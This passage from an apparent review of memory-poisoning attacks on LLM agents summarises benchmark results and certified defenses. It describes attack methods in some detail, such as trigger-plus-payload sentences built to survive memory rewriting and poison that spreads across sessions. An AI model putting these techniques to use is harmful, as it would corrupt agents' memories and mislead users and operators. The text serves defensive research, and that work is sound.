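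Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases, each with a task and an outside text that contains the attack. After the task, a language model checks whether the attacker's message is in the agent's memory. The agent then gets a related question in a new session, to test whether the stored message affects it. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They report how often messages affected the agent only for messages it had stored. In the table, "stored and used" is the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps, calculated by multiplying the two rates.

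| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, stored and used | HERMES, stored | HERMES, stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until it seems important | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
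| Malicious step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

As in version D, adding a condition made a command more likely to get through. On OpenClaw, though, most of that advantage disappeared because the agent seldom acted on what it had stored. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a sentence from a stranger's web page ends up in the most trusted part of the context. A model that had learned to obey the system prompt and ignore instructions in documents would then have a reason to obey that sentence.

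Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested a similar attack on OpenClaw and Claude Code with three Chinese models. They gave the agents a document containing an instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting the attacker's account to every new calendar event. OpenClaw stored such rules in 73.7% of tests and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions, poisoned memory led to a leak in 55.5% of tests on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. A warning in the prompt often stopped the agents from storing the rule but gave little protection once the rule was in memory. OpenClaw stored 99.4% of the rules it received as plain text but only 54.5% of those in images, perhaps because it has to open an image with a tool and then treats the contents as less trustworthy.

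### Why injection detectors miss false memories

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defenses on these attacks. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to check each text. It caught 84.4% of the attacks that had visible signs, such as a command or repetition, and 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. PIGuard caught 51.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

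Retraining helped far less against memory poisoning than against conditional injections. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose from 38.3% to 47.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. All of the gain came from attacks that looked like ordinary information, where detection rose to 46.7%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning reduced its detection rate from 67.7% to 61.6%. The difference between the two studies makes sense, because a plausible lie lacks the sentence pattern that a condition leaves. Dash and colleagues recommend checking what the agent is about to store, where it came from and whether the agent has a legitimate reason to store it.

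The software that writes an agent's memories already filters attacks partially, because it often extracts a few facts from a conversation and rewrites them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this defeats the AgentPoison attack, which succeeded 2% of the time or less on one such system, Mem0. The software discarded the attack's meaningless trigger, reworded it, or stored it separately from the payload.

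Their own attack avoids all three problems. It puts the trigger and payload in one sentence that makes sense only if they stay together, and makes the trigger look like a name, because rewriting usually preserves names. It also adjusts the trigger so that texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary entries. With one poisoned entry among 2,000 clean ones, the attack worked on 77% to 95% of queries containing the trigger, across three memory systems and three kinds of agent. The agents' accuracy on other questions stayed about the same.

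Two defenses from the backdoor literature did poorly. Rewriting every new memory and every query left the attack's success rate between 77% and 89%. A perplexity filter reduced it to 40% at the strictest setting but also removed useful memories, and accuracy on normal questions fell to 71%. The trigger looked like a name in a sensible sentence, so there was little for rewriting to disrupt or for the filter to flag.

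The model that decides what to store made a larger difference. When Wang and colleagues attacked HERMES through its chat interface, they succeeded in every test with three of the models and in 71% of tests with GPT-5.4. They succeeded in only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the poisoned entry 20% of the time. In the main experiments, where separate software did the storing and Claude only answered questions, the attack worked 88% of the time. A cautious model is therefore more useful when it decides what enters memory than when it only reads from it.

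An operator can also look for poison among the entries already in memory. Liu and colleagues add random noise to each entry's embedding and measure how well the entry holds up, much as UniGuardian masks words to see what changes. Their system, DREAM, then gives suspicious entries a lower weight w in the search:

score = w × cos(E(q), E(k))

It reduced the success rate of backdoor-style memory attacks on a medical-records agent by over 95%. DREAM doesn't delete anything, so a harmless entry that it marks down by mistake can recover.

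### Poison over many sessions

These tests mostly check one later query. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single poisoned tool result through sequences of up to 60 tasks. The benchmark has 155 such sequences and supports five memory systems. The table gives results, in percent, for an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. The first four columns of figures come from sequences within one area, such as banking. The last column comes from mixed tasks, with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

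| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Affected, optimized text | Affected, mixed tasks and full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

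Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but returned it for only a third of later tasks. It keeps the full record of a session, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often omit the poison. Mem0 was the only system that frequently failed to store the poison. To produce the optimized text, a second model repeatedly rewrote the attack based on its results on practice tasks. On Letta, the agent retrieved the optimized text about as often as the original, but the share of retrievals that led to harm rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

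Harmless memories competed with the poison for retrieval. On Letta, the share of mixed tasks in which the poison was retrieved fell from 55.7% to 7.9% once the memory was full, and the attack stopped working. The risk can still be serious when the rate per task is low, because the attack on Memora affected only 5.3% of later tasks but reached at least one task in 45.2% of the sequences. Competition also matters less when the attacker uses a trigger. Wang and colleagues increased the number of clean entries from 1,000 to 7,000, and queries with their trigger still retrieved the poisoned entry more than 95% of the time.

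The poison also spread in all five systems. When the agent acted on it, the record of that action went into memory as another poisoned entry, which could make the attacker's rule look like established practice. With the optimized text on A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these later entries. Deleting the original email, or even the first memory of it, would leave the later entries in memory. Yang and colleagues leave testing defenses to future work.

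### A vote that a few bad examples can't change

One defense against training-time poisoning has carried over to poisoned documents. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data into k parts, training a separate classifier on each, and letting the classifiers vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) writes the share of votes for answer y as

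V(y) = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ(x) = y]

where fᵢ is the classifier trained on part i, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A fixed rule that looks only at the example itself decides which part it goes into. An added example therefore affects one classifier and changes at most one vote.

Suppose a company trains 25 classifiers to sort suppliers' emails into routine and suspicious, and 17 of them call a certain email routine while 8 call it suspicious. An attacker who wants the email marked suspicious adds poisoned examples. Each can move one vote from one side to the other, which narrows the gap of nine by two. After four examples the vote is at worst 13 to 12, and the result stands. A fifth could reverse it. The company can thus be certain that no four added examples, whatever they contain, would have changed this answer. (Altering an existing example counts as removing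 one and adding another, so it may affect two votes.)

Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test answers against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs. The guarantee covers backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a model trained without poison. Injected instructions do work on clean models, so a vote among separately trained models gives no guarantee against version B.

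The guarantee would be expensive for a language model. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor. If each document could change a vote, a developer would need at least 501 models to be certain of the result, even if all of them agreed. A smaller vote might work much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. If the 250 documents were spread evenly over 25 models, each model would get ten, and even 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But each model would also learn from only a twenty-fifth of the text.

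*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies the same idea to retrieved passages with a system called RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, has a model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. If the purchasing assistant retrieves nine passages about a supplier's delivery terms and puts each in its own group, one poisoned passage can affect only one of the nine answers, whether it contains a false fact or an instruction. Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing in different words. The right answer also has to appear in enough of the clean passages. If only one email gives the supplier's new address, there is no majority to confirm it.

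### A guarantee for agent memory

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes a fixed collection of documents and a known limit on how many retrieved documents are poisoned. But agent memory keeps growing, and a persistent attacker could eventually get an entry into every group. Sharma therefore combines a randomized version of the vote with signatures.

When the agent saves a memory, trusted software uses a secret key to compute a code from the memory's content, and the system later ignores any entry without a valid code. This stopped every attack in which someone wrote directly to the database. It doesn't stop an attacker who gets the agent to save a poisoned memory, because the software gives that memory a valid code too.

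The vote is meant for this second case. The system finds the 20 signed entries closest to the query, picks five at random, and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge, which is another language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If t of the 20 entries are poisoned, the probability that a sample contains at least one is

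q = 1 − C(20 − t, 5) / C(20, 5)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For one poisoned entry, q is 0.25. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that every sample with poison in it produces a malicious answer. The attacker then needs at least three such samples out of five, which has a probability of

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

The defense therefore guarantees that one poisoned entry succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. In 450 tests, it succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93% or more without the vote. When an attacker used ordinary queries to make the agent write the poison itself, the defense reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The share of normal questions the agent answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%, and each query took ten model calls instead of one. A-MemGuard, an earlier defense without a guarantee, did at least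 as well in the same setting, with a success rate of 3.8%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned entries grows, with a limit of 40.2% for two entries and 68.4% for three. Sharma argues that companies can keep the number low by restricting how much each user may write and rejecting near-duplicates. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the number can rise without further effort from the attacker, since an agent that acts on one poisoned memory may write another.

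The proof also differs slightly from the procedure, because it assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority of the five votes, while the procedure picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one "neither" would tie. If ties went to the attacker, two poisoned samples could be enough, and the limit for one poisoned entry would be 36.7%. A rule that, in a tie, never returns an answer labeled malicious would bring the limit back to 10.4%.

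A more serious difficulty is that the defense depends on a judge to recognize malicious answers. When Sharma counted identical wordings instead of using a judge, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time in a small test, because the poisoned answers all made the same claim while the clean ones varied. With the judge, the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time on the same answers. But a company whose judge could reliably tell a false spending limit from the true one could discard every malicious answer and would hardly need a vote. For a plausible false fact, such as a supplier's new bank account, the judge may have no more information than the assistant.
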